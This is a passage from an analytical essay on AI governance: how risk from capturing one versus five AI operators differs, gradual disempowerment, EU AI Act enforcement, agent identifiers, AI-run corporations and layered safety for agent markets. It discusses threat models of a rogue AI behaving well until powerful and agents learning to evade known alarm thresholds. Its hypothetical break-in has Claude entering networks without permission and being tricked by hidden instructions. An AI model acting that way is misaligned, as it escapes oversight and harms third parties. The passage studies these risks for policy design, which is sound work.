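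Calling this "capture" would be too strong. No public evidence shows that the government obtained the uses Anthropic had refused, and advocates of oversight recommend early testing by officials. But a government that wanted to punish a company could have issued the same order. The letter of 12 June gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders had little basis for judging the motive. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but objects that this order did not come from a transparent process based on technical facts.

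Bostrom made both arguments on the scale of a civilisation. In a 2005 essay, he argued that a singleton, a single agency at the top of the world order, could prevent arms races and solve problems that need everyone's cooperation. But if it went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it, with no outside rival to correct it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagined a discovery that would let almost anyone cause mass destruction with simple materials. If only one person in a million would use it, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. He thought such a world could protect itself only with extremely effective policing and global governance, though he recognised that the same powers could help a tyrant.

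### What five operators change

These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because some concern harms that a single bad actor can cause, while others concern harms that require control of nearly everyone's system.

If each operator has a 5% chance of capture over some period, a world with one operator has a 5% chance of any harm that capture makes possible. The risk is different in a world with five independent operators.

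| What the harm requires | One operator | Five independent operators |
|---|---|---|
| Control of at least one | 5% | 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) |
| Control of a majority | 5% | 0.12% |
| Control of all | 5% | 0.00003% (0.05⁵), or about 3 in 10 million |

If each operator has an independent 5% chance of being captured, replacing one operator with five makes a successful capture over four times as likely when the captor needs only one of them, and about 160,000 times less likely when the captor needs all five. In the first case, the five would have to be guarded well enough to cut each one's chance of capture to about 1% before the overall risk returned to about 5%.

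The threat of an engineered pathogen is the clearest reason to have fewer operators. A captor who wants help designing one needs only one capable model without its safeguards, and will look for the least well-guarded operator. Models that anyone can download are even harder to control, because a correction or an order to stop does not reach copies on other people's computers. But the advantage of a single operator is smaller than the table suggests. A customer might bypass the safeguards without capturing the operator, and Anthropic doubts that any model can be made fully resistant to this. Also, if one of five operators is captured, the other four can help detect the disease and develop a vaccine.

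The reverse is true of censorship, because a captor who wants to hide a scandal from a country has to control nearly every system that people might ask. If there were five equally popular operators, capturing one would hide the scandal from a fifth of users, and any of them who asked a second chatbot could notice the omission.

Whether the risk of a coup resembles that of pathogens or that of censorship depends on how the state uses AI. If five companies each supply a fifth of an army's systems, someone who captures one company still faces the other four-fifths. If one company supplies them all, capturing it is enough, even if the public can choose from many chatbots. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers. But if one operator is far ahead, its systems might defeat those of the other four combined, so the risk of a coup depends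 on how many operators have comparable abilities.

Harms that reach only the captured operator's own customers, such as blackmail based on their conversations, fall in between. With five equal operators, such captures are five times as frequent on average, but each affects a fifth as many people, so the average number of victims is the same. As with data breaches, choosing more operators means accepting more frequent disasters in exchange for smaller ones.

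### Whether the operators are independent

The figure of 3 in 10 million assumes that capturing one operator makes it no easier to capture the next. In June 2026, the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, confirms the request to OpenAI. Although the two companies compete fiercely, they were not independent in this respect, because the same government restricted both.

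Suppose there is a 2% chance of an event that captures all five operators, such as an authoritarian government taking them over. The operators' other risks are independent, and each operator's total chance of capture is still 5%. Compared with fully independent risks, the chance that all five are captured rises from 3 in 10 million to just over 2%, about 64,000 times higher. The chance that at least one is captured drops from 23% to 16%, because captures now happen together more often. Five operators are still safer than one against censorship, but the advantage shrinks from a factor of about 160,000 to about 2.5.

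Shared software, like a shared government, could expose several AI operators at once. When OpenAI tested its defences in September, its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many popular web systems use. The flaw could have let an attacker run their own code on any affected machine. The Brotli developers had corrected the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not yet issued a new version. An intruder who knew of such a flaw could have attacked several AI companies in one night if they all ran the affected software. Operators that rent computing from the same cloud provider are also exposed together, because whoever controls that provider could cut them all off.

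Operators in rival countries share fewer of these weaknesses. The American order to Anthropic did not cover Kimi, and the US government could not have suspended Kimi in the same way. A person whose government censored every domestic chatbot might still find the truth on a foreign one, unless the government blocked that too. But because the operators answer to different governments, no single government can order all of them to refuse help with a pathogen. Countries that want protection from both dangers would need operators that are independent in most matters but bound to common limits on a few, and their governments would have to agree on which matters those are.

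### Losing influence without a captor

The danger discussed so far is that a person or group takes control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody seizes it and every AI system does what its principal asks.

According to this argument, institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. Anyone whose cooperation is necessary can bargain by threatening to withhold it. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in all these roles, people lose that bargaining power, and formal rights may not last long without it.

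Suppose taxes on workers provide 80% of a state's revenue. If half the workers go on strike, the state loses up to 40% of its income during the strike and has to negotiate. If AI companies come to pay most of the taxes and workers' share falls to 10%, the same strike costs the state up to 5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state in this position to states that live on oil revenue, which often have less need to satisfy their citizens.

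Losses in one part of society would then make recovery harder in another. Companies that no longer depend on human workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that favour automation. A government that no longer depends on human taxpayers would have less reason to resist them, and AI-produced media could make the result seem normal. Each decision might be reasonable. For example, a manager who refused to replace staff with cheaper agents could lose business to a competitor who had replaced theirs.

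Having many operators does not prevent this and might speed it up, because the pressure on the manager comes from competition. A single operator could in principle slow the process, but people would then rely on its goodwill just when they had less bargaining power, which makes capture more dangerous.

One objection is that people would still own the AI systems and could live on the income, as shareholders do now. This could keep shareholders out of poverty, but most people own few shares, and a government that no longer needed their cooperation would have less reason to share the proceeds. Another objection is that people could ask their own agents to warn them and help them organise. This might work if the agents are faithful, since a lack of time and information is one reason large groups organise badly. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weakest if it depends on people watching their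 influence decline for decades without using such help, and stronger if the first people to lose influence are also those least able to afford capable agents.

The evidence for gradual disempowerment is mostly historical comparison, and the comparison with oil states gives mixed evidence. Norway, for example, draws a large income from oil and gas and remains a stable democracy. It had a democratic government and strong unions before it found oil, so its citizens could decide how to share the money while the state still depended on them. Countries that expect AI to replace much of their labour may have a similar opportunity, but only while their workers are still hard to replace.

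## Rules for a single system and rules for many agents

Legislators who want to act while people still have that bargaining power need to decide what should trigger a legal duty. Every duty falls on a person or company, but the trigger can be a model, an operator, a data store or an agent, and each choice leaves a different gap in the rules.

| What triggers the rule | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
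| A model | Developers have to test any model above a certain size | The harm comes from several small models interacting |
| An operator | A company has to report serious incidents | The model runs on other people's computers |
| A data store | Researchers need a permit for each use of health records | Patients upload their own records to a chatbot |
| An agent | An agent has to prove who owns it before it can trade | Nobody asks for the proof |

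The EU's AI Act, the main AI law in force in December 2026, deals mostly with models and particular uses of AI. Most rules designed for agents are still proposals.

### What the EU requires of model developers

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and sets stricter duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold.

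A common estimate of training computation is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens in the training text. Apertus, a public Swiss model released in 2025, has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is a little under the threshold. A model with six times as many weights, trained on the same text, would reach almost four times the threshold.

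The threshold measures the computation used in training, so a small model could advise half of Europe's population without reaching it. The Commission can still designate such a model, partly based on how many people use it. But the test applies to one model at a time. If a network of agents became more capable than any of its members, as the patchwork hypothesis predicts, every model in it could still be below the threshold.

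All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the training material. Most must also document their models and explain the models' abilities and limits to companies that build on them, though some open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from these duties. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Their developers must attack the model to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these extra duties.

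These duties suit a shared system better than open weights, because a developer can't make a hospital install a corrected version of a model it has downloaded.

The Act also imposes duties on high-risk uses of AI, but a 2026 amendment postponed them. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit checks and the pricing of health insurance, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The duties might therefore not apply to a clinic's triage agent until 2028. They might never apply to an insurer's agent that refuses to pay for a nerve test, because the list of high-risk uses includes pricing a policy but may not include deciding a claim.

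### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion.

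The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as the 24th. The Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed.

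These powers are substantial, but the Commission still depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter in which civil society groups argue that whether the strictest duties apply depends on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to check them. A developer could avoid those duties by understating its training computation. The new EU team started small, with 38 people according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team of 38 bureaucrats*, or 36 according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 from Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter.

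According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and the products that their own developers build on them, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. If a clinic and an insurer use agents that other companies built on the same model, the AI Office supervises the model and national authorities supervise the agents. If a harm arises only when the two agents negotiate, it might be unclear which authority, if any, is responsible for it.

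### Utility rules, portable data and public models

Safety duties do not stop a dominant operator from overcharging its customers or refusing to serve them. Governments have often dealt with this problem in electricity and telephones by regulating the company as a utility, which has to serve everyone on the same terms and at prices a regulator approves.

For AI, equal terms might matter more than prices, because equal terms would prevent an operator from helping one party's campaign persuade voters while refusing to help another's. Prices would be hard to regulate because models and their costs change quickly. A regulator could instead allow the operator a fixed return on its investment, but the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this can encourage a company to build more than it needs.

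Another approach is to make it easier for users to leave. EU data protection law already lets people obtain the data they have given a company in a form that another company's software can read. This right generally does not cover what the company has inferred. The woman with the numb hand could take her messages about diabetes to another chatbot, but perhaps not the first chatbot's conclusions about her health. The new chatbot could infer many of them again from the messages. However, the right to move data does little to help users leave if no other system is good enough.

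A government could also fund a public model as an alternative to private ones. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus and published its weights, training data and methods. A public model gives hospitals and schools another option if a private operator raises its prices or withdraws. But it has to keep up with private models to be useful, and public ownership makes it easier for a government to take control of it. Publishing the weights reduces that danger, because people can keep running a copy the government has not altered.

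Opponents argue that such rules can protect the dominant company. If compliance costs every company €20 million a year, one with €20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with €40 million spends half. The AI Act's threshold spares most small developers the heaviest duties, but a newcomer challenging the leaders will probably have to cross it.

Utility regulation can exclude competitors more directly. For decades, AT&T's approved terms of service prevented American customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its telephones. In 1955 the regulator upheld the ban even for the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep calls private, but a court overturned that decision the following year. An AI operator could similarly cite safety in asking a regulator to let only its own agents connect to its system. This objection is strong against costly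 licences and exclusive terms, but much weaker against portable data and public models, which help people leave the dominant company.

### Identifying agents

When many agents interact, a regulator may not know whom to contact about a harmful one. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could then look up information such as its safety certificates or who can shut it down. They compared this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 and also having information about other 747s. They thought identifiers were most useful for systems that could have large effects, such as those that move money or contact people.

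Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to have identifiers before entering an agent market. A central directory would link each identifier to the owner's verified legal identity, and the requirement would also apply to agents that other agents create. This would provide thin identity, the link from an AI's action to a human principal.

An agent could lie about its identifier, so it would also need to sign its actions. The usual method uses two linked numbers called keys. The agent keeps a private key secret, and the directory publishes the matching public key. The agent's software uses the private key to create a signature for a message, such as "pay the clinic $80". Anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the message, for example by altering $80 to $800.

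A valid signature proves only that someone used the right key. A thief can sign with a stolen key, and hidden instructions on a web page might trick the owner's own agent into signing a payment the owner would not approve.

Identifiers also threaten privacy. If a woman's agent gives the same identifier to her clinic, her bank and a political forum, the three could link their records. Arbel and colleagues suggest that registration could work like a credit card, where the shop sees that the card is valid but only the bank knows whose it is. This would hide her name, but the clinic and the forum could still link her records by comparing identifiers. To prevent that, her agent would need a different identifier for each organization, with only the registry able to connect them.

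### Companies run by AI

Chan and colleagues' identifiers help find the people behind an agent. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the agent itself, so they propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it was on the public record.

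When someone creates an A-corp, an AI manager receives the private key that controls it. The manager can then give other AIs tokens that grant limited powers. In the story of the slow internet connection, one Claude might be able to inspect the network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. GPT-7 could read the settings, and the Qwen agents could only look at nearby routers and take notes. A bank or shop would check each token against a public registry and refuse any request outside the token's limits.

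The law would treat every signed action as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp could not argue that one of its agents had exceeded its authority. A court could trace the signature on the harmful route to a token, then to the main key and finally to the owner, without having to decide whether the eighteen Claudes were one agent or many. The A-corp would pay damages from its own assets. Its owners would normally lose only what they had invested, but they could lose more if, for example, they had ordered the wrongdoing or left the company with too little money.

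Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to insist on dealing with registered agents, but they do not think this would be enough. Pedestrians can't choose which AI-driven cars drive near them, criminals prefer anonymous agents, and a shop may prefer not to know whom it is selling to. They therefore think the law should eventually require agents to register before taking significant public actions, and require businesses to check the registration. A milder version would cover only areas such as finance, health care and driving. The closest existing laws they cite, in Wyoming and Tennessee, recognise organisations that software helps to govern.

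### Whether A-corps would become coherent

The A-corp should also provide thick identity, a lasting unit with consistent goals that a penalty can influence. Nobody would need to examine the AIs' goals, because Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would organise themselves into such units. Their argument has four steps:

1. An AI needs resources, especially computing power, to achieve almost any goal.
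2. AIs would hold resources through A-corps, and courts could take those resources away.
3. An AI that controls an A-corp will therefore share control only with AIs that have the same goals.
4. A-corps whose managers choose badly will waste their assets and close.

For example, an AI trying to book a flight to Istanbul might let another AI that prefers Copenhagen compare taxi prices, but would not let it buy tickets.

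The first step applies less to disposable agents, for the reason given earlier. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the second step, which is that an owner whose goals differ from the AIs' can withdraw the money and close the company. They suggest that an owner might let productive AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. The third step requires AIs to know which others share their goals, and they may not even know their own goals.

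The fourth step is meant to correct such mistakes, but it could be slow. Profitable human companies can survive for years while their departments work against each other. Competition also rewards A-corps for keeping their assets, which is different from obeying the law. Suppose an A-corp with $10,000 can save $3,000 by skipping a security check, with a 20% chance of causing $1 million in damage and losing a lawsuit. The expected damage to others is $200,000. But the A-corp can lose only $10,000, so its own expected loss is $2,000, and even a perfectly coherent A-corp would gain by skipping the check.

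An owner could make this problem worse by dividing agents among many small A-corps. Arbel and colleagues doubt that AIs would create a new A-corp for every instance, because registration would cost money and the division would hinder their work. But a case they cite, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), shows that the strategy can be worthwhile. A pedestrian hit by a New York taxi claimed that its owner had divided his business among ten companies, most with two cabs each and only the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable. Compulsory insurance could prevent the same problem with A-corps if the required cover depended on how much damage an agent could do.

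The claim about coherence is therefore plausible for A-corps with long-term goals and substantial assets, but for other A-corps the law would still have to rely mainly on people.

### Three objections to A-corps

Arbel and colleagues need only show that penalties change what AIs do, even if AIs have no desires or fears, as some critics will say.

A more serious worry is that a dangerous AI could behave well until its A-corp had made it powerful. Arbel and colleagues answer that an AI with hostile goals would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp would put them where a court could see and seize them. The A-corp would also give the AI a lawful way to pursue its goals. Arbel and colleagues add that other A-corps would have reason to resist a rogue one, because they benefit from trade and order. This resistance would be weak if most A-corps ran on a few models, since the same flaw could affect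 both the rogue A-corp and those expected to resist it.

The third objection is that A-corps could speed up gradual disempowerment by moving wealth to AIs. Arbel and colleagues point out that the profits might otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, and voters could limit their size or ban them from critical sectors. But if the disempowerment argument is right, voters will lose influence once the state no longer depends on taxing human workers. Relying heavily on taxes from A-corps could contribute to that loss, so the limits would have to be in place early.

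### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safety measures for large markets of agents, so that one layer can stop what another misses. They do not think any single measure could make such a market safe.

| Layer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Sets the rules under which agents deal with one another | An agent deposits a bond, which it loses if it causes harm through malice or negligence |
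| Baseline agent safety | Sets minimum standards for each agent | An overseer can stop an agent and any work it has delegated |
| Monitoring and oversight | Looks for harms that the first two layers miss | Trained people investigate unusual activity and can intervene |
| Regulation | Enforces the rules from outside the market | Agents need insurance, and no group may control too much computing power |

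Some of the market rules would make agents pay for harm they do to others. If an agent fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. The market could charge a high fee for adding such text and a low one for new, verified information. Like stock exchanges, it could also have circuit breakers that slow or stop trading when activity suddenly rises.

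Safety checks also take time and money, so careful agents might lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more. This works only if customers value safety and trust the certificates.

The safest market would be closed off from the internet and real banks, but its agents would be of little use. A patient's agent can't book an appointment if it can't contact the clinic. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that humans approve actions before they affect the outside world, but accept that there may become too many to manage. A person who spends 30 seconds on each approval can handle 960 in an eight-hour day, so ten million actions a day would require more than 10,000 people.

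Agents may also learn to stay just below a known limit, so Tomašev and colleagues want some alarm thresholds kept secret. In the simulated Cournot market described earlier, by contrast, measured collusion fell greatly under published rules with fines. A regulator could publish what it forbids and keep its detection methods secret, much as auditors do.

If each of the four layers misses one attack in ten and the failures are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past them all. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that their proposal depends on the failures being largely uncorrelated. If 2% of attacks defeat all four layers for the same reason, about 200 in 10,000 get through. This could happen if the trading agents and the AI systems that supervise them run on the same model. Many of these measures are also untested in practice.

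### Who controls the register

A market with many independent agents may still rely on one organisation to register them, hold their bonds and expel those that break the rules. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of agents, could capture this infrastructure and disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon. For example, a government that controlled the register could revoke the identity of every agent working for an opposition party. The market would then have a single point of control, even if its agents had different models, data and principals. Tomašev and colleagues say whoever runs the infrastructure has to remain accountable, but do not explain how to ensure this.

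Several competing registers would make it harder to exclude an agent, because it could move from one to another. They could also make forgery easier. Arbel and colleagues model their registry on the certificates that browsers use to verify websites, which many organisations can issue. In 2011, intruders broke into one of these organisations, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued themselves a false certificate for Google. Someone then used it to intercept the connections of people in Iran. The attackers needed to break into only one issuer, because browsers trusted every issuer.

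The choice between one register and several is similar to the choice between one AI operator and five. With several registers, someone would have to control all of them to block an agent everywhere, but only one to forge an identity. Registers could reduce the risk of forgery by publishing every certificate they issue, so that owners can look for false ones in their names.

### One organisation, a federation or nobody in charge

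The safeguards available to an organisation depend on who governs the agents it deals with. A report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguishes three situations:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent. A hospital whose own agents schedule its operating theatres can inspect or stop any of them.
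- **Federated governance.** Several organisations agree on common rules. A hospital and an insurer might use the same booking platform, where each can withdraw its own agent but can't reach inside the other's.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A patient's agent might buy medicine from an online pharmacy it knows nothing about.

Reid and colleagues find that an organisation has less control at each step and depends more on shared agreements and public infrastructure. A hospital can fix a problem itself in the first situation, but needs the other members' agreement in the second. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, propose a governance graph that could set out such an agreement. It defines who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised,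 and how to record and review the evidence. In an open environment, the hospital may have nobody to make an agreement with. A compulsory registry would make open environments more like a federation, because every agent would have to accept some common rules.

The categories describe who governs the agents and where the agents are supposed to act, not how many there are. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, which could in principle stop any of them but did not control the company they harmed. An organisation that governs all its own agents therefore still needs a plan in case they act outside its systems.

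The framework leaves out dealings between two consumers' agents, because it assumes that at least one agent belongs to an organisation. If two neighbours' agents argue over the cost of a fence, there may be no staff on either side who can monitor the exchange. The neighbours would then depend even more on public rules and on the companies that supply their agents.

### One break-in under both sets of rules

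The story of the slow internet connection shows how the two approaches divide responsibility. Suppose that the house is in the EU, that the AI Act's duties apply to the developers of Claude and GPT-7, and that the householder's agents belong to an A-corp. The table compares three possible causes of the break-in at the defence contractor.

| Cause of the break-in | Who answers under the duties on developers | Who answers under the A-corp rules |
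|---|---|---|
| Claude tends to enter networks without permission | Anthropic, if it failed to assess or reduce the risk | The householder's A-corp, up to the value of its assets |
| MeshBoost wrongly reported that the network was open to the public | Probably nobody, because no model was at fault | The householder's A-corp, which might recover the money from MeshBoost |
| A wrongdoer used GPT-7 without its safeguards, and the Qwen agents it started, to trick Claude | OpenAI, if its security or safeguards fell short | The householder's A-corp, because its agent signed the action |

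In the first case, each set of rules provides a remedy the other can't. The Commission could order Anthropic to correct every copy of Claude it runs, but a fine would not compensate the contractor. For compensation, the contractor could bring a claim against the A-corp, though this would not correct the fault in everyone else's copy. If the damage came to $200,000 and the A-corp had only $3,000, the contractor would lose the remaining $197,000 unless the householder or Anthropic was also liable.

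EU countries are due to apply a new product liability directive to software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. A patient injured by defective medical software could use it, but the contractor could not, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for work.

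The duties on developers don't fully cover the second case, because both models may have worked as intended and MeshBoost only supplied a map. The A-corp rules at least give the contractor someone to sue, because they make the A-corp responsible for whatever it signs, even if its agents acted sensibly on false information.

The third case is the hardest for both. The wrongdoer has no reason to register GPT-7 or its Qwen helpers, and a router that accepts a default password does not check for a certificate. The register contains no record of the person who planned the break-in, and the signature leads to the householder's A-corp. OpenAI might be able to cut off the wrongdoer's access to GPT-7, but the developer of Qwen can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Compulsory insurance could compensate the contractor in all three cases, but in this one the wrongdoer could still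 try the same trick on another house.
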